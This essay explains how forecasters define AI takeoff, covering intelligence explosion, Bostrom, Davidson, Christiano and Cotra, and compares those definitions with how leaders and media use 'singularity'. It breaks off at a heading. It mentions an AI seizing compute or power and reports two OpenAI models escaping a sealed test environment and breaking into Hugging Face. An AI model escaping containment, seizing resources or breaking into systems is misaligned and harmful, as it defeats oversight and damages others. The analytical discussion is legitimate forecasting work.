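# AI takeoff: what the term means, and whether many generative AI capabilities arriving together amount to one

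## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

AI takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence that people can match to either AI far beyond them or an economy that such AI has remade. Writers disagree over which of the two the term should mean. The idea tends to come up when many new AI systems appear within a few weeks. In a single week of March 2023, OpenAI launched GPT-4, Google a medical model called Med-PaLM 2, Anthropic its chatbot Claude and Tsinghua University the Chinese-English model ChatGLM, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Spring?* (2023). In the 25 days from 17 November to 11 December 2025, xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all released major models, and each model briefly led the rankings before the next overtook it, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research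 organisation RAND. In February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within minutes of each other.

When many new AI abilities appear within a few months, has the technology advanced suddenly, or has steady progress become visible all at once? News coverage looks much the same in both cases. To tell them apart, we need to know what arrived, when it first existed and what scale was used to measure it, and we need some vocabulary to discuss these things.

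### How developers build and test generative AI

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, video or computer code in response to a request. Its core is a model, a large network of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a "weight". Developers train the model on examples instead of writing its rules by hand, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes.

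The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model with broad but unrefined knowledge. In post-training, developers adapt the base model for particular uses, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems and penalising wrong ones.

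Both stages require computing power, or "compute", and so does every later use of the model. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. For about a decade, most gains came from larger training runs. Since early 2025, more of them have come from post-training and from extra compute during use, when "reasoning" models work through a problem in explicit steps before answering.

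A model is also different from the product built around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. A developer can therefore launch an impressive new product without training a new model, by giving an existing one better tools.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Once all the leading models score near the top of a benchmark, it can no longer distinguish between them. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, the best scores rose from about 44 percent in 2020 to more than 86 percent by 2024, close to the roughly 90 percent that human experts reach. A capabilities index addresses this problem by combining many benchmarks, easy and hard, into one score for a model's general ability. The main one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI),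 from the research group Epoch AI. Much like an IQ score, an ECI score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

### Four things that can arrive together

When people say that AI abilities are arriving together, they may mean any of four events. A developer may have created an ability that only its staff can use. The developer may have released it to customers or the public. The public may have learned of it through an announcement or a leak. Or people may have started using it in their jobs.

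Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows how far apart the dates can be. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document published with the model's announcement. The public learned of the model on 26 March, when Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that the company had left a draft announcement in an unsecured data store. Anthropic officially announced the model on 7 April but gave access only to a small number of partners, for defensive security work, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The general public got its first model of that class, Fable 5, on 9 June, fifteen weeks after the first internal use, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class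 model to the public*.

Use at work has no single date. In August 2026, 40.5 percent of employed Americans in the surveys behind Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* used generative AI for their jobs, but they used it in only 5.3 percent of total work hours. Those figures cover every product on the market, most of them older than Fable 5.

A cluster in one of these records need not appear in the others. Three laboratories might finish models in January, March and May and release all of them in June, which would produce a cluster of releases but no cluster of new capabilities. A single laboratory can also create the appearance of a burst. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, imagines that every other developer gives up while Anthropic holds one far stronger model in reserve. If Anthropic releases only that model, on 1 January 2027, the list of record-holding models gains one entry.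 If it instead releases a hundred small upgrades leading up to the same model on the same date, the list shows an unprecedented run of records, even though the best available AI on 1 January is identical in both cases.

### AGI, superintelligence, self-improvement and diffusion

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that is about as capable as people at most intellectual work. Writers differ on how capable it must be. Sarma and colleagues mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Others require it to equal the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. One group scores models on a battery of psychological tests, on which GPT-4 reached 27 percent of the human standard and GPT-5 reached 57 percent.

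Forecasts depend heavily on how the milestone is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. For the full automation of human labour, the median date was 2116. Both dates are out of date, since AI has advanced much faster than many of those researchers expected, but the 69-year gap between two such similar-sounding milestones shows why it matters which one a forecaster means.

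Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. How long the step from AGI to superintelligence would take is one of the main disputes about takeoff, and much of that dispute concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better still. AI can contribute a little to this process, as when a model writes some of its successor's code, but people worry about AI carrying out all or nearly all of the research. Anthropic's post *When AI builds itself* (4 June 2026) uses "full recursive self-improvement" to mean systems able to build their own successors. Scientific American reported the company's claim in that post that AI may be on the cusp of it.

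Diffusion is the spread of an existing capability into everyday use by people, firms and governments. Its breadth and depth can grow at very different speeds. ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch, a record for a consumer application at the time. Yet *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed American workers about their tasks, calls adoption "widespread but shallow". Workers in many occupations use generative AI, but within most occupations and tasks fewer than half of workers do.

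### Three ways to grow

Much of the disagreement about takeoff is about the shape of a growth curve. Suppose three quantities each start at 10 and reach 12 a year later. After that, the first keeps adding 2 a year, the second keeps growing by 20 percent a year, and the third grows by a larger percentage every year.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
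| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 14 | 14.4 | 15 |
| 3 | 16 | 17.3 | 20 |
| 4 | 18 | 20.7 | 30 |
| 5 | 20 | 24.9 | 60 |
| 6 | 22 | 29.9 | no finite value |

The formulas are 10 + 2*t*, 10 × 1.2^*t* and 60 / (6 − *t*), where *t* is the year. They are simple cases of three of the eight curves that Epoch AI fitted to AI progress in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026).

The three quantities differ in how their doubling times change. The linear one takes 5 years to double and then 10 years to double again. The exponential one doubles about every 3.8 years. The one in the right-hand column, which grows hyperbolically, doubles in 3 years, then in 18 months, then in 9 months. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into six years, and the formula gives no finite value at year 6. People who call a future AI transition a "singularity" often have this kind of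 curve in mind. No real quantity becomes infinite, so any real process must depart from the curve before year 6, though it could grow a great deal first.

The curves differ in their feedback, meaning how the speed of growth depends on the current level. If the speed stays the same whatever the level, growth is linear. If the speed rises in proportion to the level, growth is exponential, and doubling the level doubles the speed. If the speed rises with the square of the level, growth is hyperbolic, and doubling the level quadruples the speed. People who argue that recursive self-improvement will cause an explosion are, in effect, arguing that better AI speeds up AI research by more than enough to offset the research's growing difficulty.

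The early rows of the table show why a few busy months aren't enough to identify a takeoff. After two years the three quantities are 14, 14.4 and 15, so someone with noisy measurements couldn't tell which curve they were on until the curves separated clearly later.

The choice of scale can also mislead. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, exponential growth becomes a straight line. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a time horizon for each model, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. The two best-known charts of AI progress show this horizon and the ECI. Plotted in hours, the horizon has curved steeply upward, while the ECI over the same years looks much closer to a straight line. But when Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded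 roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a series of models that scores 130, 135, 140 and 145 on the index could have horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, so the same models would appear to improve steadily on one chart and explosively on the other.

Lewis makes this point and concludes, more sceptically, that no existing measure has a unit that always represents the same amount of capability. If hours of task length were such a unit, he notes, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined, which few people would accept. He thinks existing measures are fairly good at showing which of two models is better but poor at showing by how much. Epoch AI is more confident in its index. It agrees that the absolute slope means nothing, but treats a change in the slope as a sign that progress is speeding up or slowing down.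 At the least, a claim that AI is improving "exponentially" is incomplete without saying what is growing and in what units.

### The two readings

On one reading, a cluster of new capabilities is a sign of a sharp transition, in which AI has begun to improve much faster than before, perhaps because it now contributes to its own development. On the other reading, capabilities are advancing at about the same pace as they have for years, several happen to have become visible at the same time, and their effects will reach the economy gradually as people and firms learn to use them.

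The two readings can both be partly true, because they may concern different quantities. Claims of a sharp transition are usually about what the best systems can do, while claims of gradual diffusion are about how quickly those systems change work. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right. They add that the two quantities could become linked, since a sufficiently capable AI might help firms adopt it sooner. The readings contradict each other only where they make different claims about the same quantity over the same period, such as the slope of a capabilities index in 2026 or the growth of economic output in the years after it.

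## What "takeoff" means in AI forecasting

Forecasters have proposed about a dozen definitions of takeoff. Some concern the ability of the best AI system or the share of human work that AI could do, and others concern the size of the world economy or the pace of invention. The oldest definitions describe a process in which machines improve machines. They involve no measurement, and writers only later attached a length of time to the process.

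### The intelligence explosion and the hard takeoff

The statistician I. J. Good described the process in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and thought it more likely than not that someone would build it by the end of the twentieth century.

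Good predicted that machines would design better machines, but he didn't say how fast. Each generation might need a week to design the next one, or thirty years. In that passage, he also assumed that the machines would get better at design faster than the work got harder.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge was more definite about speed. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Good and argued that greater-than-human intelligence would drive much faster progress, with each new level of intelligence taking less time to arrive than the last. He reasoned that just as people can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection by trying things out in their heads, machines would be faster still because they could run those trials more quickly. He called the arrival of such intelligence "the Singularity", a point beyond which existing models of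 the future no longer work. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and he suspected that it might surprise even the researchers who set it off.

Twelve years later, in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) distinguished soft takeoff from hard takeoff. A soft takeoff takes years, and people may disagree about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff takes "perhaps less than 100 hours" and comes without obvious precursors. Vinge was hopeful about the soft version and compared the onset of the hard one to an avalanche or an earthquake.

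If a hard takeoff comes without obvious precursors, then several months of product launches with conspicuous new AI abilities are slight evidence against a hard takeoff. They fit better with a soft takeoff or no takeoff.

The best-known argument for a hard takeoff comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared an investor who puts a constant sum into a bond with one who reinvests the returns. The first gets linear growth and the second exponential growth, *dy*/*dt* = *my*, where *m* sets the pace. Human researchers work with brains that stay the same, whereas an AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking would use its gains to produce further gains. Yudkowsky argued that a chain of such processes should either peter out or go "FOOM", his word for runaway growth. The AI would speed up gently only if research became harder at exactly the right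 rate, which he thought unlikely.

He also listed ways to get a sudden jump that don't depend on this feedback. An AI could rent or seize thousands of times more computing power than it started with. If existing chips are already far more powerful than intelligence requires, the first program that could really think would do so at computer speed from the outset. He expected another jump when an AI became able to do AI theory as human researchers do. Finally, human and chimpanzee brains have fairly similar gross anatomy but produce very different results, which he took as only a light suggestion that general intelligence has a threshold.

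One commenter objected that *m* in the equation can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish a fast case from a slow one. Another noted that Yudkowsky had declined to predict the trajectory quantitatively, and asked how he could rule out a takeoff that lasted more than six months. Yudkowsky replied that one can judge the size of a target without knowing exactly where an asteroid will go. He argued that human time scales are a narrow band among all possible speeds, and he expected AI progress to be either faster or slower than that band. This argument is weaker than it looks, because AI's speed isn't a random draw from all possible speeds. As one reader answered, people do the work at the start, and an AI would still rely on the human economy for its parts for some time afterwards.

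The post was part of a late-2008 online debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, which they later published as a book. According to AISafety.info, a site that explains AI safety to newcomers, both men expected very fast change eventually. Yudkowsky expected it to happen suddenly within one self-improving system, whereas Hanson expected it to happen more gradually across many projects. "Takeoff" can therefore also imply something about whether the change happens in one system or across many projects. The same site notes that a hard takeoff doesn't require self-improvement, and that Yudkowsky now thinks ordinary work by human researchers may produce large enough leaps to cause one before self-improvement does.

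Later usage is looser. The LessWrong wiki's entry *AI takeoff* allows a hard takeoff to last minutes, days or months. A six-month transition would count as a hard takeoff under that definition but would be far too long under Vinge's usage.

### Bostrom's measure: human level to superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long it takes a machine to go from roughly human level to vastly more intelligent than all of present-day humanity combined. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, summarises his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). The categories correspond to how much people could do in response. Governments could pass laws and build institutions during a slow takeoff, but nobody could do much during one that lasted a few hours.

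The start and end of a takeoff are both hard to date, partly because AI reaches human level at different tasks at different times. Computers overtook people at arithmetic long before they could hold a conversation. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra calls AGI and superintelligence "very slippery" terms. Cotra (2026) observes in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to have a less capable kind of AI in mind. They date the start of takeoff earlier, so the takeoff they predict looks longer. A forecaster who reserves the term AGI for AI that can do every intellectual job would date the start later and might predict a takeoff of months, even if both forecasters agreed about what would happen in each year.

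Bostrom's measure also leaves out everything AI does before it reaches human level, which makes it less useful for judging whether a takeoff has already begun. The next measure covers that earlier period.

### Davidson's measure: a fifth of cognitive work to all of it

Tom Davidson thought that most of the real disagreement about speed concerned the period when AI is weaker than people overall but already has huge effects. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, he defined takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, which is about where Bostrom's measure starts.

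In that definition, a cognitive task is any part of a job that the brain does or that someone could in principle do remotely, so a plumber performs cognitive tasks when working out how to fix a leak. Davidson weights each task by the share of all 2020 earnings paid for doing it. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their software and working methods, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" also requires enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as are needed to replace everyone doing the task. A system that could do half of all cognitive work would not have automated that half if the world's chips could run only one copy.

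Davidson admits that the 20 percent starting point is fairly arbitrary. At 5 percent, a single success such as self-driving cars might be enough to mark the start of takeoff, and at 50 percent AI might already have transformed the economy. He put the value of the 20 percent level at about $10 trillion a year, which is a fifth of what went to human labour, or roughly half of the world's $100 trillion or so in output.

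Davidson's scale measures what AI could do if organisations wanted it to, whether or not they have adopted it. The share of work hours in which people use generative AI therefore does not show where AI is on that scale. The true figure could be higher, because firms are slow to adopt AI, or lower, because using AI during an hour of work is far from having it do all the work.

Davidson estimated how long takeoff would last by dividing the growth needed in effective compute by the growth expected each year, both measured in factors of ten. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted upwards for better algorithms. He guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much of it as AI able to do a fifth of them. That is four factors of ten, though he considered anything from one to eight plausible. With human effort and investment alone, the largest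 training runs would gain about half a factor of ten a year, so takeoff would last eight years. In a fuller model, in which AI also helps with the research as it improves, the same guesses gave five years. When he ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, the median was about three years, and in a tenth of the runs takeoff lasted less than ten months.

Scott Alexander, reviewing the model on his blog Astral Codex Ten, called every number in it an educated guess at best and a wild guess at worst. That seems fair, so the three-year median is more useful as an illustration of the measure than as evidence about what will happen.

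### Christiano's test: doublings of world output

In a 2018 blog post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that doesn't require judging how intelligent a machine is. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If the one-year doubling comes first, the takeoff is fast. He added that in a slow takeoff, an eight-year doubling should similarly come before a two-year doubling. If output never doubles within a year, arguably no takeoff has happened.

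Even a "slow" takeoff would be fast. For output to double in four years, the world economy would have to grow by about 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent recently. In a slow takeoff, as Christiano describes it, people live through some years of large but limited change before the overwhelming change arrives.

History contains few fast takeoffs by this standard. AI Impacts looked for periods in which world output doubled without first having doubled over an interval four times as long. It found only two candidates, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The Industrial Revolution doesn't qualify. In the historical data that Davidson used for the full *Takeoff speeds report*, the world economy took 539 years to complete the doubling that ended around 1500, then 223, 83 and 33 years for the doublings that ended in 1820, 1870 and 1913. Each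 of the last three doublings took between a third and a half as long as the one before, short of the fourfold drop that would count as fast.

Davidson turned this into his own rule. He divides each doubling time by the next one and calls a ratio of 4 or more "fast" and a ratio of 2 or less "slow". He doesn't label ratios in between.

A takeoff can count as slow under Christiano's test and still feel abrupt, as the post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows with a simple model. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for human workers and its output triples every year, while human output, for simplicity, stays constant at 1. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output is also 1, because the total then rises from 2 to 4 as AI output goes from 1 to 3. Four years earlier, AI output was about 0.01 and the total about 1.01. The total therefore almost doubled over those four years, and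 ordinary growth in human output would make up the difference. The takeoff counts as slow, although AI output went from about 1 percent of human output to 300 percent in five years. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the total would grow by only about half in the four years before the first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as fast.

World output is useful because statisticians already measure it, but it may not reflect what AI can do. The *Takeoff speeds report* therefore separates capability takeoff from impact takeoff and gives an example in each direction. Regulation and safety concerns might hold back very capable AI for decades, so output could rise slowly even though ability rose fast. Or regulation might keep AI almost entirely out of the economy until a system that people can't control seizes power by force, in which case people tracking output would get no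 warning.

Physical limits matter too, because building a house takes materials as well as thinking. In Davidson's growth model, even an unlimited supply of AI thinking raises world output only about fourfold if the stock of machines and buildings and the level of technology stay fixed. He concludes that economic signs may appear long after dangerous abilities do, and he treats output as more important but harder to forecast.

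### Newer measures from Cotra and the AI Futures Project

Cotra also prefers to look at effects in the outside world, but she measures takeoff speed in years of technological progress. One year of progress is the average yearly improvement over the past twenty years in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. If AI took over all the intellectual work in those fields in 2028, the speed of takeoff would be the number of these years of progress made in each calendar year from then on.

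Cotra describes three views about that number. On the fast view, AI that fully automates AI research becomes incomprehensibly superhuman within months. Physical technology hardly changes at first, but then centuries' worth of inventions follow in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, the feedback has to run through factories, chips and robots as well as software, so it takes years to build up. People see physical signs of it before AI can do all of scientists' work. On the third view, which Cotra calls no takeoff, automating science makes research modestly faster or merely keeps it from stagnating.

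She thinks many people who now expect AGI soon but aren't worried about it hold the third view. In her opinion, much of the old argument about whether AGI was near has become an argument about this number. The number also affects how much a lead in AI would matter. On the fast view, a country six months ahead in AI could end up centuries ahead in weapons, while on the third view it would be perhaps six months ahead. The measure is hard to apply because nobody has an agreed way of counting years of progress in materials science, let alone adding them to years of progress in rocketry.

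The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, largely drops the term AGI and uses a sequence of milestones instead. It defines takeoff as the time from the first milestone in the table to the last. These milestones come from its *AI Futures Model* (2025).

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace the whole coding staff of a company project that is trying to build AGI |
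| Superhuman AI Researcher | Replace the project's human researchers too, with judgement about experiments that matches the best human's |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Beat the project's best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher there |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | Equal or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial Superintelligence | Beat the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

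The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* restates the first milestone in everyday terms. A company building AGI has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This definition is clearer than "human level" and needs no scale of intelligence, although no company is likely to test it by giving up one or the other.

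The milestones start with coding because the group mainly models how AI speeds up AI research, and it expects coding to be automated before the judgement researchers need to choose good experiments. The upper milestones depend on differences in ability between people, which nobody can measure precisely across all cognitive tasks. The group describes its translation from research ability to general ability as very rough.

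### Why "slow" can mean sooner

Christiano's slow takeoff might take only a few years, while Bostrom's takes at least decades. The word "slow" is also confusing because many people use it to mean smooth, with no sudden leap, and they may still expect AI to improve extremely quickly.

Alexander had used "slow takeoff" in this way himself, and did "penance" for it on Astral Codex Ten. He compared AI progress to the side of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only a little higher or lower than the point a millimetre away. He added that in one sense a slow takeoff has to be faster than a fast one.

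A made-up example shows why. Suppose that human-level AI is twelve years of research away at the present pace. In one world, AI doesn't help researchers until a final insight makes everything work, so human-level AI appears suddenly in year twelve. In another world, weaker AI helps along the way. The first four years' worth of research takes four years, the next four takes two years at double speed, and the last four takes one year at quadruple speed, so human-level AI arrives in year seven. The second world's takeoff is the one usually called "slow", yet that world is ahead of the "fast" one from year four until the sudden insight.

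The comparison assumes that the final insight comes no sooner than ordinary research would have produced it. But someone might stumble on it in year three, and then the sudden takeoff would come first. Alexander's "has to" is too strong, though it is quite possible that the slow takeoff would arrive sooner. People new to the subject will probably take "slow" to mean "we have plenty of time".

Forecasters also describe takeoff as soft or hard, smooth or sharp, gradual or abrupt, and continuous or discontinuous. These terms describe the shape of the change better, but they don't indicate how long it takes. AISafety.info points out that a continuous takeoff can eventually become very fast, and that Christiano considers an intelligence explosion "very likely" even though he predicts a slow takeoff.

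When a takeoff starts, how long it lasts and whether it contains a jump are separate questions. For example, twenty years from now, simply training larger models might take AI from economically transformative to superintelligent in twelve months without a jump. That takeoff would be late, short and smooth. Whether a step is large enough to count as a jump depends on the trend before it, so whether a takeoff is "discontinuous" has to be measured separately.

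### One imagined history under every definition

To see how the definitions differ, suppose that AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks in 2027 and all of them in 2030, and that superintelligence arrives in 2031. Suppose also that world output is 100 in 2028, reaches 200 in 2032 and doubles again to 400 in 2033.

| Definition | Relevant part of the history | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
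| Vinge: hours without warning, or years | About four years, with obvious precursors | Soft |
| Bostrom: human level to superintelligence | 2030 to 2031 | Moderate |
| Davidson: 20 to 100 percent of cognitive tasks | 2027 to 2030 | Three years, close to his median |
| Christiano: four-year doubling before one-year doubling | 2028 to 2032, then 2032 to 2033 | Slow |
| Davidson: ratio of successive doubling times | Four years divided by one year is 4 | Fast |
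| Cotra: years of technological progress per calendar year | No figure for physical technology | Undecided |
| AI Futures Project: Automated Coder to superintelligence | Coding automated by 2030 at the latest | At least a year |

Different definitions classify the same seven years as soft, moderate, slow and fast. Christiano's test and Davidson's ratio disagree even though Davidson derived the ratio from the test. The takeoff is slow by Christiano's test because world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. But it falls just inside Davidson's fast category because four years is exactly four times one year. The earlier drop in doubling time is even steeper, from about 19 years recently to four.

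Christiano's full wording gives a mixed result if output grows by 3 percent a year until 2028 and then evenly until 2032. This growth counts as slow on the main test but narrowly fails the companion test, which requires an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Output is about 168 in 2031 and more than doubles in the two years to 2033. It was about 86 in 2023, so it had not quite doubled in the eight years before that two-year doubling began.

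We would need more facts to fill in the empty cells in the table. If each year after 2030 brought as much progress in physical technology as ten years did before, Cotra would see a takeoff. If each year brought only 1.2 years' worth, she would see little or none, even though superintelligence existed and output was soaring, perhaps because huge numbers of AI workers were applying existing methods. To judge whether this was a FOOM in Yudkowsky's original sense, we would need to know whether a single system had pulled far ahead of all the others. In speed, this history falls within the narrow range of human time scales that he expected AI to skip.

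Small changes to the history affect some verdicts but not others. If superintelligence arrives in 2055 instead of 2031, the takeoff changes from moderate to slow by Bostrom's definition, but Davidson's figure is still three years and both output tests give the same results. If AI instead develops in the same way and on the same dates, but regulation holds world output growth to 3 percent until 2032 and output then doubles in a year, the takeoff becomes fast by Christiano's definition.

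Adding forty major releases to the history would not change any verdict in the table, whether they all came in March 2029 or were spread evenly over three years, because none of these definitions depends on the number of releases. At most, a cluster of releases can be evidence that one of the quantities the definitions do depend on has changed.

The strength of that evidence will depend on which quantity forecasters use to measure takeoff. On Davidson's measure, the releases of March 2029 matter if the new systems could take over a larger share of cognitive work than February's systems could. Forty products built on one existing model might add nothing. For the AI Futures Project, one system that could replace a company's programmers would matter more than the other thirty-nine. On Bostrom's definition, takeoff would not yet have begun, because human-level AI would still be a year away. Christiano's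 test could not be applied until world output had doubled, and by then the releases would add little evidence.

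## How company leaders, journalists and commentators use the word

In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He didn't say what had taken off, or when. The rest of the essay describes mild change. Altman found the world "much less weird than it seems like it should be", and he expected people in the 2030s to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes, even as intelligence and energy became extremely abundant. His main reason for thinking something had begun was that researchers could now use AI to do AI research faster. He conceded that this was different from an AI system updating its own code with no help, and called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

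Altman went further on 25 July 2026, telling the podcast Relentless that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and has warned about AI for years, wrote "We are in the Singularity" on X in reply to a post about recent advances that included the break-in, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

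ABC News then explained the word in two different ways within about a day. The title of its video, *OpenAI CEO on AI surpassing human intelligence* (2026), equates the singularity with machines overtaking people. Zahn's article for the network, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), defines it as the point at which AI can improve itself. These are different events, because AI that is weaker than people overall might still improve itself, and people might build AI smarter than themselves without AI's help.

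In the Fortune article *Past the event horizon?*, Kahn (2025) described "takeoff" as a term of art for the moment AI begins to improve itself, and placed Altman in the slow-takeoff camp, or at least the "slowish" one.

### Four claims that share a word

People who say that a takeoff or a singularity is under way may mean that AI has crossed a threshold, that progress has reached a certain speed, that AI is contributing to its own improvement, or just that a great deal is happening. Altman's essay includes some of each. These claims differ most in what evidence would disprove them.

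Kahn's threshold is clear enough to test, but very low. In support of Altman, he cited an experiment by the AI researcher Jeff Clune and a team at the Tokyo company Sakana AI. They built a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write software. The agent studied the logs of its own test performance, made one change to its own code and took the test again. The team kept every working version in an archive, even those that scored worse than the versions they came from, so the agent could return to an old one and try a different change. After 80 generations, its score on SWE-bench, a common coding benchmark, had risen from 20 to 50 percent.

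By Kahn's definition, takeoff had started. But the agent was rewriting the code around a language model, not improving the model itself, and many of its changes still helped when the researchers swapped in a different model. If one modest success is enough to count as takeoff, no later observation could show that takeoff hasn't begun, so we learn very little from being told that it has.

Riemer and Peter (2026), two researchers at the University of Sydney, use a much stricter definition in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. Following Vinge, they say a singularity requires machine intelligence that exceeds human intelligence and repeatedly improves itself. They argue that today's AI does neither. A model's weights stay fixed once training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so, and every improvement still depends on a process that people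 start. They also think human and machine intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale, since AI far outperforms people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do.

Their point about who starts the process can be tested, because someone could one day observe AI starting and running the training of its own successors. Their point about the ladder implies that it is meaningless to say AI has surpassed people, which seems too strong. We can compare AI with people task by task, and AI that beat the top experts at virtually every cognitive task would have surpassed people even if the tasks don't lie on one scale.

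Definitions of "singularity" have varied, which suggests that the word lacks the precise meaning Riemer and Peter say it has. Tom Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects definitions of this and related terms from 1965 onwards. In 2008 Hanson used "singularity" for an overwhelming departure from past trends, after which the world economy might double in a week to a month. In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus defined it as the time when economic growth passes 20 percent a year. By that definition Altman's July remark was false, because the world economy is growing far more slowly.

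Nobody can check whether the world has crossed the threshold Altman named, the event horizon. An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return, and a traveller crossing into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special. A world that had passed such a point might look just like one that hadn't. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 448*, reports a different use of the metaphor, for a point beyond which it becomes increasingly hard to reason about the future. If Altman meant that, it is odd that he went on to forecast useful robots for 2027 and family life in the 2030s.

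Claims about speed are easier to test if the speaker names a quantity and a period. Altman wrote that technological progress "will keep accelerating". If an agreed measure of progress rose no faster over the next few years than over the last few, that would be evidence against his claim. He also said scientists had told him that AI made them two or three times more productive. An experiment could check this by comparing their work with and without AI.

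His description of the curve is less useful as evidence. He wrote that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". An exponential curve looks this way from every point. If something doubles every year, then in any year it is 32 times its size five years earlier and one thirty-second of its size five years later. This was as true in 2015 as in 2025, so the curve's appearance gives no reason to say that takeoff started in one of those years rather than the other.

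In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam describes a "fast takeoff" as what might follow if each generation of AI built a better successor faster than the last generation did, with capabilities surging to superintelligence in a year, months or even days. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, introduced "fast takeoff" and "FOOM" as two names for the same event, which would create a technological Singularity.

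Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but he estimates that this feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He says he could be wrong, and better data could settle the question. If each new generation of AI took as long to build as the one before, despite ever more help from AI, that would be evidence against the runaway version of the claim. A speed-up wouldn't be enough to prove that version, because a company can also go faster by hiring people or buying chips.

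Speakers often make no claim as definite as these. Alex Wissner-Gross (2026) opened *Welcome to December 6, 2026*, a roundup of AI news, with the line "The Singularity has started publishing its loss curves", after OpenAI and Anthropic had shared charts of how well their models predict text. Musk's post is probably another example. No observation could show such remarks to be false. As Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, if the transformation begins while daily life still seems normal, people can treat every new capability as another sign of it. A lack of excitement is equally consistent with the transformation, because Altman expects wonders to "become routine, and then table stakes".

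Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the Hugging Face incident was not a singularity because AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. OpenAI's models were working on a task that people had given them, and the company could still shut them down. Jackson's conditions are open to dispute, but observers can tell whether AI has met them.

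### The move to "recursive self-improvement"

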